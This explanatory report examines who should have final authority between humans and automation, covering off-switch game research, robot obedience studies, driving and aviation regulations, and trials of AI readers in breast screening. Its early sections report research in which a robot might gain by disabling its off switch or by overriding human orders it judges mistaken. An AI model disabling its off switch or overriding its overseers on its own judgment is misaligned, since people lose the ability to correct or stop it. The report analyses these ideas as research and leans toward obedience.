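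Shifting authority to the automation when it agrees with the human creates a problem if the automation treats each minute of agreement as evidence that it has understood the driver. It becomes more certain, so it has less to gain from yielding when the driver objects. In today's cars, the designers decide whether the automation yields, but they could make the same mistake by treating a long record of agreement as proof that the software is right.

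Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a case where the human should not have the last word. A toddler is travelling alone to preschool in an autonomous car. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so they say it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* represents less extreme human error by assuming that people mostly choose wrongly when little is at stake. But in *Who's the Boss?*, drivers hit obstacles they could not see, so they were wrong when much was at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of belief or error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players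 who cannot observe everything.

Designers could make a robot easier to overrule by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and getting it to wait reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's use of the off switch. If it could learn this another way, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

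### What obedience costs

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a long series of orders from a human who sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences. It compares a blindly obedient robot, which follows every order, with one that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever serves those preferences best, even if the latest order was different.

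Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the average benefit of using the second robot instead of the obedient one. The advantage is zero whenever the second robot obeys, so it can only gain one by sometimes disobeying. They prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human always gives the best order. The advantage eventually grows larger with a more error-prone human, but it takes longer to develop because the orders are less reliable evidence of what the human wants.

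Suppose a driver chooses between two routes each day, and on 10% of days picks the worse one, which takes ten minutes longer. A car that always obeys loses an average of one minute a day. A car that has learned the driver's preferences perfectly disobeys on those days and loses no time, so its autonomy advantage is one minute a day.

Now suppose the car's model leaves something out. On 20% of days, the driver has a passenger who gets carsick on winding roads, which makes the route the car chooses the worse one, and the car still takes it. If each mistake is still as bad as a ten-minute delay, the car loses an average of two minutes a day, while an obedient car would still lose only one. The autonomy advantage is now minus one minute. The car follows 74% of the driver's orders, while a car with a complete model would follow 90%. In this example, disobedience helps only if the gaps in the car's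 model matter on fewer days than the driver makes mistakes.

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions at each step. Robots whose models omitted things the human cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A wrong estimate of how often the human erred did not matter for robots that used the simple method of inferring whichever preferences made the human's past orders most likely.

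They also propose a way for the robot to detect a faulty model. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in the simulation, and checks whether each one would be the best choice under any preferences its model allows. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this test improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not harm the others. Under this test, a conflict that the robot cannot explain counts as evidence against its model, whereas an agreement rule only registers that the two choices differ.

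Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually be able to decide when to obey, but should lean toward obedience for now. Their model treats human mistakes as random noise, though they acknowledge that people don't really err this way. A driver who overlooks motorcyclists whenever the sun is low makes the same error repeatedly, and a robot that learned from this driver's orders could mistake the habit for a preference.

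### Arbiters in name only

These arguments hold only if the human can exercise final authority in practice. An arbiter without the time, information or skill to judge a case will rarely change the outcome but can still be blamed for it. Drivers of partly automated cars may be close to this position. George and colleagues cite research showing that people feel less like the cause of an action as automation increases. Evaluations of cars on sale also suggest that drivers often misunderstand how well they and the system can react, while manufacturers use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

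Zerilli and colleagues identify four difficulties for people who supervise machines. The machine may be too fast or complex to follow. People cannot watch for rare faults for long, they come to trust a machine that is nearly always right, and their skills fade without practice. Adding more supervisors may not help, because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort than they would alone.

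This objection is most damaging to the argument from responsibility, which assumes that it is unfair to blame people for outcomes they could not change. A nominal arbiter, who has an override but cannot use it in time, cannot change the outcome, so blaming them is still unfair even though the override makes them look responsible.

Much of the argument for making the human the final arbiter comes from work on meaningful human control, a principle that *Meaningful human control* (2021) traces to debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it and be in a position to take moral responsibility for what it does. In the Delft simulator,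 drivers' comments suggested that they felt more of this kind of control when the automation gently guided them in the direction they wanted.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires the person at the wheel to have the last word. The person who satisfies the tracing condition could be an engineer. Tracking can favour the machine, because a person's immediate action may conflict with their deeper reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can respond perfectly to the action while failing to respond to the reasons. A car that lets a sleepy driver steer off the road follows the driver's input but not their wish to get home alive. The paper describes the main task as closing a "control gap" by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame for harm.

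*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a more practical test, with four conditions that an overseer has to meet to reduce risk. Each can fail in its own way:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | A way to change the system or its effects | The steering motor is too strong to push against |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it | Nine of 13 robot operators miss the signals that the robot is returning to base |
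| Self-control | Command of their own actions | The driver is falling asleep |
| Fitting intentions | An intention to reduce the risk | A reader approves every result to finish early |

An override button gives operators only causal power over the system. Zerilli and colleagues similarly say that control is effective only if operators can correct or stop the system in time to prevent the worst effects.

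When people cannot supervise a machine effectively, Zerilli and colleagues recommend changing the design instead of relying on a human arbiter. For high-stakes decisions, one option is to use the machine only once it is significantly better than people. Another is to use a machine so obviously fallible that people stay alert, though Zerilli and colleagues urge caution here. They favour splitting the task and giving the machine only the parts it does almost perfectly, while effectively barring people from interfering in those parts. Their main example is the New Zealand claims system.

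Splitting the task between the human and the automation prevents most conflicts, so an arbiter is rarely needed. Steering is harder to split, because their choices must result in a single wheel angle.

### What the law requires

Road law originally assumed that a driver would always be in charge. The Vienna Convention of 1968 states that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle." Kelsch (2012), in *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, takes this to mean that drivers must be able to override the automation. But he reports that researchers testing automatic emergency steering in simulators, with torques between 4.5 and 9.9 newton-metres, had not yet found a good compromise between letting drivers override the system and letting it avoid the obstacle.

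UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies the same principle to Level 2 cars. It makes the driver solely responsible for controlling the vehicle and requires a safe way to override or switch off the system at any time. Drivers can override it with the steering wheel, brake, accelerator or transmission. They must also have enough time to react to the system's actions and stay in control, which manufacturers can help ensure by limiting how strongly the system steers.

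The regulation's introduction warns that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it improves. Cars must therefore monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, although this cannot directly show whether the driver is paying attention.

The original regulation had detailed rules only for manoeuvres that the driver commands or confirms. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UN working party endorsed new rules in January 2026 that would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. That would move these cars from level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale to level 6 or higher, across the line Inagaki drew for human authority, but the driver would remain fully responsible. ETSC, a road-safety group that opposes the change, argues that people are poorly suited to watching a machine for long periods and then intervening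 in a split second.

The law no longer requires a human driver for fully automated driving. According to a UK government memorandum (2021), an amendment to the Vienna Convention treats the driver requirement as satisfied when a vehicle uses an automated driving system under certain conditions. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such systems in June 2026. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to cover vehicles without driver controls. The new rules require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. This standard is lower than the one Zerilli and colleagues propose, since a system can meet it by matching a competent driver.

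*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to halt the system in a safe state. Article 14 doesn't specify when overseers should override the system.

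The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One person's agreement with the machine is not enough, and if either person rejects the match, nobody may act on it.

If each person wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. But two people comparing the same similar-looking faces are likely to share some errors, which could raise the figure to as much as 10%. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

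As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review). For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Such products include medical devices, so the later date will probably apply to AI that reads mammograms.

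## Human arbitration tested in breast screening

Screening programmes record which women later develop cancer, so researchers can check whether a human arbiter was right to overrule an AI program. They can rarely check a driver's override on a real road, because they don't know what would have happened if the automation had kept steering.

### Three ways to share the reading

The simplest design replaces the second of the two human readers with an AI program that reads each image independently. If the program agrees with the first reader, usually nobody else looks at the image. If it disagrees, the case goes to arbitration.

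*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening*, a 2023 paper, proposes a more cautious design in which the AI's reading counts only if it matches the first human reader's. Otherwise a second person reads the mammogram, and the case continues as if the AI had never been involved. This is close to a pure version of the scheme, since the AI has authority only when it agrees with the human.

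In a third design, the AI decides alone when it is confident, and two radiologists read only the remaining cases. Authority therefore depends on the AI's confidence rather than on whether it agrees with a radiologist.

Suppose a mammogram contains a faint tumour that the first human reader would overlook. What happens next depends on the design and on whether the AI overlooks it too:

| Design | The AI flags the tumour | The AI overlooks the tumour |
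| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reader | Arbiters decide | Cleared after one human reading |
| Supporting reader | A second person reads it, and arbiters decide only if that person flags it | Cleared after one human reading |
| AI alone when confident | Recalled with no human reading if the AI is confident; otherwise two people read it | Cleared with no human reading if the AI is confident; otherwise two people read it |

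All three designs would have missed a cancer that the Dutch screening programme caught. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto describes a 52-year-old woman whose first radiologist saw nothing wrong and whose second saw something suspicious. Arbiters recalled her, and she had an early, non-invasive cancer. Researchers later ran an AI program on her images, and it confidently classed them as normal. If that program had replaced the second radiologist, it would have agreed with the first, and no arbiter would have seen the case.

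The case comes from Sarah Verboom and colleagues' study of the third design. They set the AI's confidence limits on half of a collection of 41,469 past mammograms and tested them on the other half. The AI decided alone on 38% of examinations. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, versus 23.9 with double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 under both. (Allegretto gives these figures as percentages, but the collection had only 366 cancers, so they must be per 1,000.) The design leaves radiologists to decide the examinations that the AI is uncertain about, and Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on those.

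Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran a trial in which nobody read the images that the AI classed as low risk. For standard digital mammograms, this cut the workload by 62% and found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, but increased recalls. The trial did not show that the design was no worse than double reading.

The supporting-reader paper simulated its design on 280,594 past cases from 180,542 women. The AI agreed with the first reader on 245,395 of them (87%), so those cases would not have needed a second person. The other 35,199 would all have gone to arbitration if the AI had been an independent reader. Under the supporting design, they went to a second person instead. In 30,143 of them, the second person had agreed with the first, so their decision stood despite the AI's disagreement. Only the remaining 5,056 reached arbitration.

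This avoids a great deal of arbitration, but it means the AI can never catch a cancer that both people overlook. In the simulation, screening performed at least as well as with two human readers on every measure. However, the simulation used the decisions of second readers who had seen an ordinary mix of cases, whereas under the supporting design they would see only disputed ones. A second reader who could see the first reader's verdict would also know the AI's, since it would have to be the opposite. Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes mammography AI, funded the study, according to its earlier conference abstract on the work, *Safe and effective integration of AI as supporting reader* (2022).

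### An AI second reader and 22 human arbiters

Simulations like this one have to assume what arbiters would do, but Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate the cases. They started with 50,000 women, most of them screened in 2016, and excluded 4,398, nearly all because the AI could not process their images, which left 45,602. The human arm used both readers' original decisions. The AI arm replaced only the second reader's decisions with those of Google's system. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged.

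The two arms produced 8,732 cases for arbitration. Twenty-two experienced readers from the two centres judged them in pairs. Each pair looked at the woman's current mammogram and any from the previous round, then at the first reader's notes. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score or explanation. They then agreed on whether to recall the woman.

The arbiters therefore had no earlier decision to defend, unlike a driver in conflict with a steering controller, although a few may have read some of the same mammograms years before, since they worked at the same centres. Their decisions also had no effect on any patient, which may have made them more or less cautious than usual.

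Over 39 months of follow-up, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 235. The table shows how many in each group were flagged by at least one reader before arbitration and how many would have been recalled after it. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not.

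| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity is low in both arms because the original screening missed just over half of these cancers, some of which may not have been visible yet.

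After arbitration, the AI arm had slightly higher overall sensitivity and specificity than the human arm. Warren and colleagues had set out to show that it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it met that criterion easily. The margin was generous for specificity, since a five-point drop would have more than doubled the number of women recalled, but the AI arm's specificity was 0.3 points higher. Its sensitivity was 1.2 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), so the apparent gain in cancer detection may be due to chance.

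Most of the AI's advantage in early detection disappeared during arbitration. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that the original screening missed, compared with 51 in the human arm. Afterwards, the figures were 31 and 21.

A companion study shows that leaving out arbitration can be misleading. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the same AI system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK services. They calculated that replacing the second reader with it would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall, but no arbiter reviewed the cases. In Warren's study, the AI arm also flagged 17% more cancers than the human arm before arbitration (473 compared with 403), but its lead fell to less than 3% after arbitration (356 compared with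 347).

### What the arbiters overruled

In the AI arm, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms and 117 correct flags, compared with about 2,300 false alarms and 56 correct flags in the human arm. The AI had made 93 of the 117 correct flags, sometimes together with the first reader, and the first reader alone had made the other 24.

The arbiters were usually right to overrule the AI. They considered 3,124 cases in which it had flagged a woman without cancer, and cleared 2,307 of them. They wrongly overruled it in another 93 cases, so they were right in 96% of the 2,400 cases in which they overruled it. That high rate partly reflects the fact that most of the flags were false. An arbiter who overruled the AI every time would have been right in at least 87% of cases, but would have missed every cancer that only the AI had flagged.

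The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A woman recalled unnecessarily goes through an anxious wait and further tests. A woman wrongly cleared may not be diagnosed until she has symptoms or comes back for screening three years later. The arbiters spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for each cancer they missed.

Upholding every AI flag would have been a poor alternative. About one in 26 of the women whose AI flags the arbiters overruled had cancer, compared with one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm. To recall the 93 with cancer, the two centres would also have had to recall 2,307 women without it, more than doubling their recalls. It matters more whether the arbiters could have picked out the 93 from the rest.

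### Could the arbiters have known?

Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the places where experts had marked the cancers. Nine of the 93 women had no expert marking. For the other 84, the AI had marked:

| Area marked by the AI | Women |
| --- | --- |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

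In the last 36 cases, the arbiters had little reason to accept the AI's verdict. They looked at the area in the box and correctly rejected it. The AI was right to recall these women but for the wrong reason, so a study that compared only verdicts would count the arbiters' rejections as human errors.

The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are the clearest missed opportunities. If the arbiters had upheld those, sensitivity in the AI arm would have risen from 49.2% to about 52.6%. If they had upheld all 48 cases in which the AI marked a cancer, it would have risen to about 56%. Both figures are optimistic, because arbiters who accepted these marks would probably have accepted more similar-looking false alarms.

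Even a correct mark was not always easy to recognise. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, so a correct mark often appeared alongside false ones. Of the 93 cancers, 80 were interval or next-round cancers, which the original screening had also missed. The arbiters said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of these cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm.

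Earlier mammograms may also have contributed to the mistakes. The arbiters could compare images over time, while the AI used only the current ones. An area that has not changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, so this comparison is supposed to improve human judgment. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all women whose cases were arbitrated in the AI arm. Among women with an earlier mammogram, the arbiters said it had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases, but also in 60% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, so the comparison probably explains only some of the mistakes.

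Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, reducing its false marks, and showing its confidence in each box. They also suggest telling arbiters how cases turned out. Without that feedback, an arbiter who wrongly overrules the AI may never find out, since the cancer may not appear for years.

### When the first reader is an AI

People might also overrule an AI simply because it is an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. They saw marks from a first reader, either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI program, and knew which it was only half the time. They could accept, delete or add marks, and their decision was final, so in effect they arbitrated every case.

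Second readers were more critical of the AI. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Second readers also corrected the AI more often when they knew it was an AI (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't). Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised many false alarms and second readers did not remove enough of them.

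The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had correctly marked. Prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation, because the readers knew the marks came from an AI in only seven of the 13 cases. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were subtle, that some boxes were too large or too small, and that the AI's many false alarms overloaded the readers. The last explanation fits Warren's finding that the overruled cases had more false marks than usual.

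The study included far more cancers than ordinary screening and no earlier mammograms, so its readers were probably more alert and less well informed than usual. But Sossavi and colleagues point to similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with real patients. In its consensus meetings, radiologists gave less weight to the AI's flags than to those of other radiologists.

### Arbitration with real patients

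de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI as an additional reader in a live service in Aberdeen. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, without seeing the AI's opinion. If the AI flagged a woman whom they had cleared, arbiters took another look. They reviewed 1,345 women in this way, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 women had already been through routine arbitration, so the AI's marks led to a different decision on a case that arbiters had already considered.

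That is one more cancer per 1,000 women, compared with about 0.2 in Warren's study. Part of the difference may be because the AI in Aberdeen added to the work of two readers, while in London it replaced one of the two readers and had to make up for the cancers that person would have found. But the studies used different AI systems and different women, so it is hard to say how much the design mattered. The additional reviews also increased recalls by 11%.

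The arbiters rejected 96% of the AI's flags, often quickly. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the reviews and recalled only seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. Their most common reason for rejecting a flag, given in 54% of cases, was that the area had not changed notably since the last mammogram. In another 30%, they said the marked area looked benign, and in only 2.4% they said they could see no lesion.

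Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 women the arbiters cleared had cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not complete. A much larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, has the same gap. Its AI "safety net" alerted radiologists when they cleared an image the AI had classified as suspicious. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review that covers the study's 463,094 women, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the radiologists were right to reject the alerts they did.

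### How much work agreement saves

In Warren's study, replacing the second reader cut the number of screen readings from 91,204 to 45,602, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase depended on local practice, with a rise of 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall.

An arbitration takes longer than a reading. Warren and colleagues assume it takes five times as long and put the total saving in reader time at 40%, although their own counts give about 34% on that assumption. The AI saved 45,602 readings, and the 1,834 additional arbitrations took as much time as 9,170 readings. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel out the saving. Kelly and colleagues make the same assumption and estimate a saving of 32%. Their estimate includes women whose images the AI could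 not read, who would still need two human readers.

The number of arbiters also affects how many human readings the AI saves. De Vries and colleagues simulated a version of the supporting-reader design in which the AI replaced the second human reader only when it and the first reader both cleared a woman. This would have cut human readings by 37% without missing any cancer that routine screening found. When they also counted the live reviews of women whom only the AI had flagged, the saving fell to 31% with one arbiter per review, 25% with two and 19% with three.

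Conflicts can also increase when neither the AI nor the readers have changed. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at 12 London sites across two services, with a threshold based on 2016 mammograms. In the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They attribute this partly to newer X-ray machines. After they raised the threshold, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still well above their target of at most two percentage points over the human rate. In a live service, those flags would have sent many more cases to arbitration, and busier arbiters might have spent less time on each.

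Reading mammograms is also only a small part of a breast radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* surveyed all 16 breast centres in Norway and found that screen-reading took up about 9% of radiologists' working days in 2024. Saving a third of that would free about 3% of their time. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes a new UK trial of AI in screening but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

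### Trials with and without results

Published trial results are mostly encouraging, but the trials tested different designs. De Vries and colleagues report that replacing one of two radiologists with AI in ScreenTrustCAD found 4% more cancers and led to 4% fewer recalls. According to Sossavi and colleagues, it also increased arbitrations by 38%. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 80,000 women in its safety analysis, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. This approach found about one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Because MASAI allocated readers by risk rather than by agreement, its results provide little evidence about whether agreement is a good reason to skip the second reader.

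A trial in Leeds called LIBRA looked directly at how an AI's opinion affects arbiters. Its trial registry entry, *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (ISRCTN, 2023), describes a plan to screen about 6,900 women. Two people would read every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. For half of the women, the arbiters would then receive that opinion as a third reading, and any disagreement among the three readings would trigger arbitration. The researchers could compare how often arbiters agreed with the AI when they knew its opinion and when they did not. Recruitment was due to end in February 2024, but the entry lists no results.

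The largest test is only beginning. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that the UK health service had started recruiting for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) sets out its three arms, which the trial will assign at random by clinic day:

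- **Standard screening.** Two people read every mammogram.
- **AI as second reader.** The AI reads after one person has done so.
- **AI triage.** The AI reads first. One person reads the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, all knowing the AI's result. Images with a very high score always go to arbitration.

People make the final decision in every arm of EDITH. The trial also sets a stricter standard than Warren and colleagues did, allowing at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women, while a five-point drop in specificity would allow about 50. An AI arm must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women to count as a meaningful improvement. The second-reader arm will fall well short if it only repeats the London result of 0.2.

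The trial will also record arbitration rates, readers' behaviour and interval cancers, which could show whether arbiters working with real patients dismiss too many of the AI's correct flags. Enrolment is due to run until November 2028 and the final analysis needs about three more years of follow-up, so a full answer is unlikely before late 2031.

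## When the automation is given the last word

Arbiters in breast screening can spend several minutes on a mammogram, but a driver about to hit a stopped car may have one second, and a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot decide anything. In such emergencies, designers sometimes let the automation act without the human's consent, or even against their wishes. This reverses the scheme, because authority moves to the automation when the two conflict instead of when they agree.

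Inagaki and Sheridan argue that safety sometimes requires giving the automation the last word. A person may fail to take a necessary action, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or may take an unsafe one, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car. In both cases, a computer that detects the problem can warn the person or act by itself.

### Warning or braking

In the braking case, the traffic is either safe or unsafe, and the driver is either braking or not. The computer has to judge both, and it can be wrong about either:

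| True situation | What the computer should do | What happens if it errs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe, driver not braking | Warn or brake | No help, and probably a crash |
| Unsafe, driver braking | Nothing | A redundant warning, or harder braking than the driver expected |
| Safe, driver not braking | Nothing | A false warning, or an emergency stop for no reason |

A warning prevents a crash only if three things go right, so its success rate is a product of three probabilities:

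P(computer detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds in time)

Automatic braking needs only the first two, so in this model it always prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. But its false alarms do more harm, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h is one second from hitting a stationary car. The driver's car covers about 14 metres in that time, and full braking on a dry road can stop it in about 12. Automatic brakes that respond at once will therefore just prevent the crash. To prevent it after a warning, the driver would have to start braking within about 0.13 seconds, which nobody can do.

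Now suppose the computer checks 100 dangerous moments and 100,000 safe ones, all with the driver not braking. It detects 95% of the dangers and wrongly detects danger in 0.1% of the safe moments, so it intervenes correctly 95 times and wrongly 100 times. The share of drivers who respond in time is invented for the first two rows:

| Time left | Drivers who respond in time | Crashes a warning prevents | Crashes braking prevents |
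| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 95% | 90 | 95 |
| 2 seconds | 60% | 57 | 95 |
| 1 second | 0% | 0 | 95 |

Inagaki and Sheridan's model implies a single condition for when the computer should act, though they don't state it. If false warnings do no harm, braking is better than warning when the harm from the additional crashes it prevents exceeds the harm from its 100 needless stops. With three seconds left, a crash has to be about 21 times as bad as a needless stop. With two seconds left, it has to be 2.6 times as bad, and with one, only slightly worse.

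Waiting also lets the computer collect more evidence and raise fewer false alarms, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond. A system that only warns must therefore decide earlier than one that acts by itself, which can wait until the last moment.

The model assumes that the computer detects dangers at the same rate whether or not the driver has noticed them. This assumption fails if fog hides a stopped car from both the driver and the camera, because the computer then does worse on the dangers that drivers miss. If it detected only 80% of those, braking would prevent 80 crashes instead of 95, even if it still detected 95% of all dangers.

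### Blocking what the driver wants to do

For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with two kinds of physical intervention. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while.

Suppose the computer recognises 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of approaching vehicles. Hard protection then prevents about 86 of every 100 dangerous lane changes. If 80% of drivers abandon the lane change when the wheel stiffens, soft protection prevents 68, and if 60% heed a warning, a warning prevents 51. But if the computer also falsely detects a vehicle in 2% of clear lanes, it will oppose 18 of every 1,000 safe lane changes. Hard protection blocks all 18, while soft protection lets the driver override the resistance by steering harder.

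Inferring that a driver intends to change lane, for instance from glances at the mirror, is also harder than detecting braking. A mistake can have milder consequences, though, because a driver who isn't planning to change lane may never feel the wheel stiffen but would hear a needless warning.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so false alarms can't explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The drivers in *Who's the Boss?* who held on to the wheel when the automation swerved may have reacted the same way.

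Authority can also depend on how much time is left. Inagaki analysed engine failure during take-off. If an engine fails, pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1 and continue if it is above. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start to slow down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like a failed engine.

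Inagaki compared expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make this decision. The pilot should have authority well below V1, where there is time to think, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, it depends on the circumstances. Replacing the message "Engine failure" with "Go" or "Abort" would help pilots because they would no longer have to work out what the failure implies at their current speed. But in later experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could move between pilot and computer.

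### Brakes, flight limits and pull-ups

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to estimate the time to a collision. It normally warns the driver first and brakes if they don't respond. UN Regulation No 152, which covers these systems in cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard.

Automatic braking's record fits the model well. Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with only a collision warning ran into the car ahead 27% less often than similar cars without one. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Buyers of the two kinds of car may have driven differently, but the gap is large. In a later study of systems that brake for pedestrians, Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads at night, where drivers also have the most trouble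 seeing pedestrians.

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls if that angle gets too high. Airbus uses hard protection, so in normal operation the pilot of an A320 cannot bank beyond 67 degrees however far they push the stick. Boeing chose soft protection for the 777, so its pilots can exceed the limits by using more force. An Airbus crew can remove the limits by switching off some of the computers that supply air data, but this takes time and knowledge.

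Nobody can count the stalls these limits have prevented, but investigators have documented some cases in which the limits failed. In 2008, a Qantas A330 abruptly pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring 119 people. Australian investigators found that one unit had sent brief bursts of false angle-of-attack data, which the flight computers failed to filter out even though the aircraft had three sources of that data.

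A Lufthansa A321 had a different sensor fault after leaving Bilbao in 2014. Two of its three angle sensors froze at nearly the same position, so the computers relied on that pair instead of the third, which still worked. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The crew later switched off part of the air data system and landed safely. The two sensors agreed because they had the same fault, and a human and an automation can agree for the same reason.

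Automatic ground-collision avoidance protects fighter pilots who become disoriented, distracted or unconscious. In the system that Inagaki describes, the computer first tells the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so aggressively, the computer does not intervene. Otherwise, it takes control and pulls up. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with a version that pilots can override. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and waits until almost the last moment before rolling the aircraft upright and climbing.

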